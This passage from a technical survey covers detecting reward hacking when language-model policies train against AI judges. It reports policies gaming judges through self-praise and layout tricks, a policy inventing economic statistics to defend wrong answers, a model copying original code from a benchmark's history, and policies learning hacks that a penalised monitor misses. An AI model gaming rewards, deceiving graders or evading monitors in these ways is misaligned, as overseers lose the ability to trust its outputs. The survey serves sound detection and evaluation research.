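Policies found a bonus sooner when the feature already tended to occur in good answers. In the first 60 steps, the odds of the rewarded words or closing phrases appearing were about the same in good answers as in poor ones. The odds of self-praise appearing were only about half as high in good answers, so training on quality did little to make it more common. The researchers suspect that, in the two settings without hacking, the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in the time available.

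The agent, built on the model Qwen3.5-plus, saw only the step numbers, questions, rubrics, answers and training rewards. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed which feature had spread, and counted that feature at steps in between to narrow down the date. Four of its six estimates fell within the range, and the other two were five or six steps too early. Each search cost about five cents.

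The monitor seems to have worked because it compared answers over time. A simpler monitor, which used the same model but examined sampled steps one at a time, detected nothing in three of the six runs. Showing it the rewards did not help. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found a similar advantage with records of coding agents. GPT-5.2 detected 63% of the hacks when it compared several records, and 45% when it saw each one alone.

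All six runs in the CHERRL test contained hacking, so the test does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm when answers change in harmless ways, as they often do during training. The agent was also better at identifying when a change happened than at explaining it. In the run that rewarded warm closing phrases, for example, it attributed the change to padding with commentary. Every planted feature was also visible on the surface of the text. If the medical policy learned to give false reassurance in varied, ordinary language, there might be no phrase to count.

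### Changing the layout of an answer

Developers can change an answer themselves and see whether the judge's score changes, rather than wait for a pattern to spread. Su did this by adding headings and bullet points. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) turned the idea into a systematic check, the Evaluator Stress Test, in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*.

For each answer, they make five versions that change the layout, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs, while keeping the meaning and almost the same length. They make five more that keep the layout but paraphrase or condense the text. Let F be the average drop in the judge's score when the layout changes, and W the average drop when the wording changes. The test flags an answer when

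F ÷ (F + W)

is above a threshold of about 0.6. A high value suggests that the answer owes its score mainly to its layout.

In one of the paper's examples, a judge scored two summaries 8.2 and 8.1 out of 10, while people scored them 5.1 and 7.9. For the summary people preferred, F was 0.08 and W was 0.15, so the ratio was 0.35 and the test did not flag it. For the other, F was 0.31 and W was −0.12, because rewording raised its score. The test correctly flagged this summary, but the ratio was about 1.6, although the paper describes it as always lying between 0 and 1. If rewording had raised the score by more than 0.31, the ratio would have been negative and the test would have missed the problem.

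On 1,200 outputs that people had labelled, 74.2% of those the full detector flagged had really exploited the judge (its precision), and it flagged 78.6% of all the outputs that had (its recall). About 17% of the outputs exploited the judge. At that rate, the detector would catch about 134 of 171 exploiting outputs in every 1,000 outputs and raise about 47 false alarms. On older reinforcement-learning tasks, such as video games and simulated robots, precision was 78.4% and recall 81.7%.

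The language-model figures are probably a little too high. They are the same as the results for the best of eight combinations of task and judge, so they cannot be the average of all eight. Elsewhere the paper gives 71.7% and 75.2% for the same detector.

The full detector needs people because, besides the layout test and a check on the policy's reasoning, it includes a tracker that measures how closely the judge's scores follow human ratings. To see what each part contributes, Akter and colleagues collected 450 outputs with faults that remain when the layout changes.

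| Fault | Caught by the layout test | Caught by tracking human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Confident false statements | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistakes | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% |

So the part that works without human ratings misses most of the errors that would matter in medical advice. For example, a judge that treats ibuprofen as always safe with blood-pressure tablets will make the same mistake whether the answer is written in bullet points or paragraphs.

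### Measuring effort

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) assume that a model that has found a loophole can earn its reward without most of this reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at several points, make the model answer immediately, and record the average reward at each point. The score is the area under the curve that plots average reward against the share of reasoning used.

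Suppose they cut the reasoning at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A policy that works through a problem might earn average rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, which gives an area of about 0.33. A policy that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.8 at the start and 1 at every later point, which gives an area of about 0.98. The researchers flag an answer if its area is larger than the policy's average before training.

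They tested the method on planted loopholes. In mathematics, the prompt contained the right answer disguised as a problem number, or the checker accepted any negative number. In programming, the prompt contained a solution, or the checker accepted any program containing the word "else". To find out which answers depended on a hint, they replaced the hint with a wrong one. A policy that had solved the problem would still answer correctly.

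The scores here are F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. For hints in mathematics, the effort measure scored close to 1.0, while a much larger model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. In programming, the effort measure scored 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1. The reasoning often looked sound because the policy had worked backwards from the answer it already had.

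The effort measure did less well in a later test. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) applied it to checkpoints where hacking was present but not yet dominant. The measure scored about 0.6 on programming and on logic questions from law-school admission tests, and no more than 0.53 early in training on mathematics.

The paper's own method did better, at about 0.8 on programming and logic. For each piece of reasoning, it calculates how the policy's parameters would have to change to make that reasoning more likely. It compresses the result into a short list of numbers, called a "fingerprint", and sorts the fingerprints into two groups. A reviewer then reads 16 examples from each group and decides which group contains the cheating. The reviewer in the experiments was a strong AI model, so the method still needs some outside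 judgement, though less than a held-out judge does.

The link between effort and honesty can fail in both directions. When a problem has become easy for a policy, the policy may be able to answer early in its reasoning. If it still reasons at length, its honest answer looks like cheating. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring this effect on questions known to contain no loophole. Policies generally relied less on their reasoning for multiple-choice questions. One small policy stopped writing any reasoning for its programs, so there was none to cut.

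Deception can also require substantial reasoning. The policy that Wen and colleagues trained invented economic statistics to defend a wrong answer, which does not obviously take less reasoning than making an honest argument. The amount of reasoning is therefore a better signal of leaked answers and flawed checkers than of persuasive wrong answers.

### Planted faults and unknown ones

Researchers tested the log-reading agent on planted faults, the effort measure mostly on planted faults, and the Evaluator Stress Test on faults that people had labelled. Such tests are necessary because researchers can't score a detector without knowing which answers are bad, but they also make the problem easier. A planted fault is usually simple, frequent and the only one of its kind, while a real judge may have many small weaknesses at once.

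Wen and colleagues' probe detected planted sabotage but not errors from ordinary training. Newer monitors of a model's internal activations have not settled the question. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) used only one benchmark, and *hacktrace* (2026) relied on hidden tests and a judge to label its monitor's training examples.

Two of the experiments came closer to ordinary conditions. One tested the self-internalization gap on a weak judge's own errors instead of planted ones, but checked it only against other AI judges. The other used logic questions with a natural loophole too, since a policy could earn reward by guessing among the options. But the researchers chose these questions because they already knew about the loophole, and they used GPT-5 to classify which answers were guesses.

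The clearest discovery of an unknown fault came from a method that does not try to recognise cheating at all. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, compare what different groups of AI agents do and leave it to a person to decide whether an unusual habit is a problem. Their tool has a language model summarise each action in a line or two and places similar summaries close together on a map. At each point on the map, it calculates

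difference = density of one group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions.

A reviewer then looks at the places where the difference is largest.

The researchers applied this to Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from a software project. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, looked through the project's history unusually often. After less than ten minutes of reviewing actions, the researchers found that the model was copying the original code, which was still in the history. When the benchmark's maintainers closed the loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each.

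An AI judge might not have helped. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another benchmark, it described looking at the history as routine. It identified the problem only after they gave it a report of the exploit.

A developer could use the same method to compare the medical policy at steps 100 and 500, although Zhong and colleagues compared different models and different tasks, not checkpoints. It would work best for a behaviour that is common at one checkpoint and rare at the other. A fault that affects only a few answers may not form a visible cluster, and one that is equally common at both checkpoints would produce no difference. The reviewer must also recognise that a behaviour is bad, which is easier for copied code than for subtly wrong medical advice.

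### Training on the warning signal

Once a signal seems to work, adding it to the reward can train the policy to avoid whatever sets it off while leaving failures that the signal misses. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), a weak monitor could detect some kinds of reward hacking but not others. When the researchers penalised the hacks it caught, the policies ended up with a high rate of hacks it could not catch, so the monitor's count of hacks would fall while the problem remained.

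Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect penalising low effort to have the same result, because a policy could learn to reveal its shortcut only at the end of its reasoning, but they did not test this.

Filtering the training data is a milder use of a signal. Wang, Pham and colleagues stopped training early, used fingerprints to discard suspicious answers, and trained the policy to imitate the rest. The policy's true accuracy in mathematics rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% when they chose the answers at random and 48.4% for a policy that had never seen the loophole. They could measure this gain because they had a separate test, with deliberately wrong hints, that they did not use to choose the answers. A developer who filters with the only available signal has no separate test for measuring the gain.

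## How many outputs must be checked, which ones, and how are the results read together?

Gold labels are scarce, but developers can easily collect the training judge's verdicts on many outputs. They can combine the two by measuring the judge's error rates on a small labelled sample and using those rates to correct its approval rate on the other outputs.

### Correcting approval for the judge's errors

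The correction comes from solving the approval identity for C, the share of outputs that are correct:

C = (approval − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it this way and traces it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening.

Before training, the medical judge in the earlier example approved 62.5% of answers, with a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.40 and a true-positive rate (TPR) of 0.85. The formula gives 0.225 ÷ 0.45 = 0.50, which is right. After training, the judge approves 69.25%, and the formula with the old error rates gives 0.2925 ÷ 0.45 = 0.65. But if the failure is concealed, the FPR has risen to 0.535, and the formula with the new rates gives 0.1575 ÷ 0.315 = 0.50. In that case, the 15-point gain calculated with the old rates is false.

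If only the FPR has changed, the old rates overestimate C by

(1 − C) × (new FPR − old FPR) ÷ (TPR − old FPR).

The correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) still works when accuracy changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Optimization breaks this condition because it changes which wrong answers the policy gives. Developers therefore have to measure the error rates again on outputs from the trained policy.

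*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives an example of how badly borrowed error rates can mislead. It used two judges to compare Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones than Qwen's. The uncorrected scores put Gemma 12 or 13 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same set of error rates made the error worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind according to one judge and 22 points behind according to the other.

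Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the estimates became too uncertain to use. With one judge, the 95% range for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points. The formula divides by TPR − FPR, which is close to zero when a judge barely separates correct outputs from incorrect ones, so small errors in the measured rates become large errors in C.

Prediction-powered inference avoids this division. It takes the judge's approval rate on a large sample and corrects it by the average difference between gold labels and the judge's verdicts in a small one. Suppose the judge approves 69.25% of 10,000 medical answers. In a labelled sample of 400, it approves 277 answers and the doctors approve 200, a difference of 19.25 percentage points. The estimate is 69.25 − 19.25 = 50%. On the biology questions, a refined version put the right model ahead, but by 13 to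 15 points instead of 4.8. This method also needs new labels for every checkpoint.

A small gold sample can show whether an old correction still holds. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fitted a correction to one policy's outputs and tested whether its average error was zero on each of four others. The correction passed for three policies and failed for the fourth, a deliberately unhelpful one whose quality it overestimated. When a correction fails, they advise refitting it or reporting no absolute score. However, their gold labels came from GPT-5. An openly unhelpful policy is also probably easier to detect than one that has learned to satisfy the judge.

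### Judges go out of date

A judge's error rates can change even if no policy trains against it. In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) divided models into a weaker group, which solved about 25% of a set of olympiad-style math problems, and a stronger group, which solved about 45%. They trained judges to pick the correct solution from two written by the same model. Across three base models and three training methods, every judge trained on the weaker group's solutions did worse on the stronger group's.

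Retraining the judges on the stronger group's solutions always helped, by up to 7.6 percentage points, and they remained nearly as good on the older solutions. Almost all the judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training, so a judge's measured error rates may be too low if the gold tasks include questions it trained on.

Singh and colleagues compared different models, not checkpoints of one policy, so their experiment does not include the effect of optimizing against the judge.

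### How many outputs to check

The number depends mostly on how small a change the developers want to detect. To compare an FPR of p₁ at one checkpoint with p₂ at another, they need about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

wrong outputs from each checkpoint, where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 stand for two conventional choices. If nothing has changed, the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time (the significance level). If the rate really has changed from p₁ to p₂, the test detects it 80% of the time (the power).

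| Change in FPR | Wrong outputs per checkpoint | All outputs, if 30% are wrong | All outputs, if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% → 7.5% | 1,470 | 4,900 | 14,700 |
| 5% → 10% | 435 | 1,450 | 4,350 |
| 5% → 20% | 76 | 250 | 760 |
| 40% → 53.5% | 214 | 710 | 2,140 |

The last two columns are larger because only wrong outputs count towards the FPR, and finding them requires gold labels. For gold tasks, the answer key supplies the labels with little effort. If doctors need ten minutes to label each answer, 1,450 answers take about 240 hours per checkpoint. As the policy improves, doctors have to read more answers to find enough errors.

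Detecting a large change takes far fewer labels. For example, 67 wrong answers from each checkpoint would be enough to detect a rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, as large as the one Wen and colleagues found.

Developers who test every checkpoint will also see more false alarms. If nothing changes and they make 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. They can keep the overall chance near 5% by setting a stricter level, but they would then need about 830 wrong outputs per checkpoint, instead of 435, to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. Drawing a fresh sample and testing again after a first alarm usually takes less work.

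If an audit of 300 randomly sampled outputs finds no serious failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a sample of 300 would contain no failures about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). More generally, finding no failures in n outputs gives an upper limit of about 3 ÷ n on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 outputs. These figures assume that reviewers catch every failure in the sample. If they catch only half, the upper limit doubles.

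A random sample can also contain too few of the cases that matter. If a failure affects only 2% of users, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a sample of 300 conversations would include about six with those users.

### How many gold labels a judge can save

Developers with few gold labels might hope to compensate by collecting many more verdicts from an AI judge. Suppose they have 100 gold labels and 10,000 verdicts, and want to show that fewer than 25% of the policy's answers are wrong. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this situation. It estimates the judge's error rates from the gold labels and adds a safety margin because those estimates are uncertain.

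Suppose 75 of the 100 labelled answers are correct, and the judge has the medical judge's original error rates. Because of the wide margin, the policy passes only if its corrected accuracy is at least about 90%. If the developers ignored the judge and used only the 100 gold labels, an accuracy of 82% would be enough. With a better judge, which accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the required corrected accuracy falls to 80%. Almost all of the margin comes from having only 100 gold labels, so even a million verdicts from the judge would hardly reduce it.

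Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a more general limit. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels, with 1 for an accepted or correct output and 0 otherwise. For randomly chosen outputs, even an unlimited number of verdicts can't be worth more than multiplying the number of gold labels by

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²).

If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the policy's answers are, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the value of the gold labels.

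A judge like this makes at least as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to find. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct and the judge gives 900 right verdicts, accepting 50 of the 100 wrong answers and rejecting 50 correct ones. Half of its rejections are then mistakes. Here ρ² is about 0.20, so 400 gold labels combined with the judge's verdicts give about as precise an estimate as 500 gold labels alone.

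The formula also shows that a concealed failure makes the judge less useful. Before training, the medical judge's verdicts make each gold label worth 1.28 labels. After the FPR has risen to 0.535, each is worth only 1.13, so the judge saves fewer labels when the developers most need to know the policy's true quality.

Dorner and colleagues also estimated the largest possible savings on two public benchmarks. In their main experiments, the savings factor was often far below two, and it exceeded two only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. The limit does not apply if checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For instance, a judge that can run a program may recognise errors in it far more reliably than it could write the program.

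High agreement with experts does not make a judge's raw scores reliable for comparing checkpoints either. If a judge agrees with the gold labels on 90% of each policy's outputs, its errors can raise one policy's score by 10 points and lower the other's by 10. In the worst case, it can rank two policies wrongly even if their true accuracies differ by almost 20 points, and neighbouring checkpoints rarely differ by that much.

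### Which outputs to check first

A concealed failure consists of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, so it makes sense to check accepted outputs first. But to calculate the FPR, the developers also need to check some rejected outputs, because these include the rest of the wrong outputs.

Suppose the developers give the doctors 300 accepted answers and 100 rejected ones, and the doctors find that 116 of the accepted answers and 76 of the rejected ones are wrong. The judge accepted 69.25% of all answers, so wrong answers that it accepted make up 0.6925 × 116 ÷ 300 = 26.8% of the total. Wrong answers that it rejected make up 0.3075 × 76 ÷ 100 = 23.4%. The FPR is therefore 26.8 ÷ (26.8 + 23.4), or about 53%. Without this weighting, the developers would calculate 116 ÷ 192, or 60%, because they deliberately sampled accepted answers at a higher rate than rejected ones.

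The accepted outputs with the highest scores deserve extra attention because training makes them more common. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result of training depends more on the reward's accuracy for the best outputs than on its average accuracy. A judge that is usually right can therefore still do a lot of harm to training if it is wrong about the outputs it scores highest.

The developers can also check outputs that the training judge accepts and a held-out judge rejects. In the earlier example of two judges with overlapping errors, this would find 12 of the 20 errors that the training judge accepted, but miss the 8 that both judges accepted. Every audit should therefore include a random sample of outputs.

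Disagreement may be less useful for choosing examples to repair a judge. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) chose examples where the training judge disagreed with an expert or where its repeated grades varied most. Instructions based on these examples brought the judge no closer to the expert than instructions based on randomly chosen examples. However, they chose from only about 100 outputs, and they were trying to improve the judge's grades, not to find unknown failures.

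### Predicting which flaw training will exploit

Developers who know of several flaws in a judge have to decide which to fix first. Lyu and colleagues found that exposure (how often the policy produces a pattern times how often the judge accepts it) was better than the false positive rate alone at predicting which pattern the policy would exploit first.

They then recorded predictions before ten more runs. In four of these, they repeated an earlier run but blocked one known pattern with a rule, as a developer might after finding a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in three of the four runs, while the FPR alone predicted it in none. Blocking the pattern that the judge accepted most often did not change which pattern the policy exploited first. Blocking the pattern that the policy had exploited in the earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, after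 which the policy exploited another pattern.

The other six runs used two patterns each, chosen so that exposure pointed to a different pattern than either the FPR or the policy's habits did. Lyu and colleagues predicted the right pattern in all six, along with a range of steps in which exploitation would begin. The timing is roughly predictable because a pattern seems to take over only after it has been rewarded a few hundred times. Doubling a pattern's exposure cuts the time to reach that number by about half.

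A sample of 4,000 outputs from the starting policy, about 5% of the outputs in one training run, was enough to estimate how often it produced each pattern. But exposure predicts only the first flaw. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first, even though its exposure had been lower at the start. Developers therefore have to measure exposure again as training proceeds and after each repair.

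All of this evidence comes from one small policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems. The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the examples used to prepare the policy for the main runs, and 3% to 3.8% of those used for the six runs with two patterns. The results are therefore weak evidence about which flaw a large model would exploit first in medical advice.

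### How a held-out check wears out

A check becomes less trustworthy each time developers use it to make a decision. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the developers test each on a different set of 400 questions. On average, the best score will be about 3.5 points too high by chance alone. If they release that checkpoint and report its score, they will claim an improvement that does not exist.

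*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tested a statistical correction for this effect in simulations. The correction reduced the inflation in the winner's score, but could not reliably rank models whose true scores differed by half a percentage point. A simpler remedy is to collect new answers, using one set of questions to choose a checkpoint and another to measure its quality.

Repairing a judge causes the same problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge of code quality whose instructions were tuned on 15 software directories. Its ratings exactly matched those of human engineers 80% of the time on those 15, but matched the reference ratings only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. A stronger model supplied the reference ratings for the other 39, so part of the gap may come from differences between its ratings and human ones.

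Wahi's later system releases less information from its held-out set. The program that improves an agent's instructions receives only the training cases, and the coordinator records the held-out pass rate but never the details of a failure. In the largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Each held-out case accounts for more than 5 points, so the held-out gain is encouraging but imprecise.

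*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a way to limit access to held-out data, called a "reusable holdout", in which analysts can consult the data only through an algorithm. The number of questions the algorithm can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the analysts don't overfit too many times. A similar precaution for training is to report only whether a checkpoint has passed, and only at a few planned times.

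The strictest version is a final set that nobody uses until the developers have chosen a checkpoint. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes this for comparing models from different companies, which would have to submit a fixed model before seeing the questions. It reports that when researchers wrote a new version of a well-known set of grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of some models fell by up to 13%. It also cites evidence that companies had tested as many as 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and disclosed only the best.

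If a final set shows a failure and the developers repair the policy in response, they need another untouched set to test the repaired version. They can prepare for this by writing extra questions at the start and opening them in batches.

If developers have used a held-out judge's objections to improve the training judge, the two may now share blind spots, and testing with new questions does not fix that. The final check then needs gold labels, experts or a judge that played no part in improving the training judge.

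### Refreshing the training judge

Once a check reveals a failure, the developers can stop training, collect expert verdicts on the policy's latest outputs, and use them to improve the training judge. Ye and Benton repeated this cycle while training Qwen3-8B to write stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI alignment research. In each case, a stronger Claude model served as the expert, and the training judge was initially a copy of the policy's own model.

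A success score of 100% means that the policy improved as much as policies trained directly on the expert's grades. That direct training took on the order of 100,000 grades.

| Training judge | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge, stopped near its peak | 8% | 39% |
| New instructions based on expert feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
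| Retrained on the expert's written grading | 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

Giving the judge new instructions helped with the stories at first, but rewriting the instructions further gained little. On the research plans, the judge with new instructions was no better than the original. Retraining the judge worked much better. The expert's written reasons also mattered: a judge retrained only on the scores was exploited within 200 steps of every update.

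The "few" expert grades still numbered in the thousands. The story judge with new instructions used about 3,000, and a doctor grading that many outputs at ten minutes each would need 500 hours. Ye and Benton used most of these grades to detect when training had gone too far and to choose between versions of the judge. They checked 100 outputs at a time and stopped training when the expert's score clearly fell, because they found the damage hard to undo.

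The experts in this study were AI models, and each method had only one or two runs, so it is unclear how well the cycle would work with human experts, who get tired and disagree with one another. A refreshed judge also has new error rates, which the developers have to measure before using the correction formula again.

### Reading the results together

No single check can separate all the possible explanations, but the pattern of results across checks usually narrows them down. Before comparing patterns, the developers should confirm that each change is larger than the sampling error, and treat scores that differ by less than that as equal.

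Developers should also split the results by type of fault, because a gain on one type can offset a loss on another in the average. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes policies trained on a weighted sum of rubric criteria. The policies covered more of the required content, but their answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by physician-written criteria that training had not used. Easy criteria had made up for missed critical ones. A developer who looked only at coverage would have seen a real gain but missed the decline in appropriateness.

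A rising FPR is harder to interpret when accuracy is also rising. The developers can then compare the checkpoints on only the questions that both got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did.

When the judges and the gold labels disagree, the gold labels should take precedence once someone has checked the answer key. Experts should decide anything the key does not cover. In the table, "FPR" means the training judge's false-positive rate on gold tasks. The experts review ordinary outputs without knowing which checkpoint produced them.

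| Training judge | Held-out judge | Gold tasks | Experts | What it suggests | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Accuracy rises, FPR level | Find fewer errors | Real gain | Measure the chosen checkpoint once on the untouched set |
| Levels off or falls | Levels off or falls | Accuracy levels off or falls slowly, FPR level | Find errors that are no harder to catch | Graceful degradation | Confirm on fresh questions and compare with the best earlier checkpoint |
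| Rises | Levels off or falls | Accuracy levels off or falls, FPR rises | Find more errors among accepted outputs | Concealed failure | Stop training and examine outputs that only the training judge accepts |
| Rises | Rises | Accuracy levels off or falls, FPR rises | Find errors that both judges accept | Shared blind spot | Test a judge with source documents, or one that first writes its own answer, on those errors |
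| Rises | Rises | Accuracy rises, FPR level | Object to faults the gold tasks do not cover | Shared blind spot outside the gold tasks | Turn the objections into new gold tasks and run both checkpoints on them |
| Rises | Falls | Accuracy rises, FPR level | Side with the training judge on disputed outputs | Real gain that the held-out judge cannot recognise | Replace the held-out judge and grade the same outputs again |
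| Rises | Rises | Accuracy rises, FPR rises | Find fewer but subtler errors | Undecided: real gain, perhaps with more convincing errors | Compare the FPR on questions that both checkpoints got wrong |
| Rises | Levels off | Changes within sampling error | Disagree with one another | Undecided | Calculate the sample size needed and label a fresh random sample |
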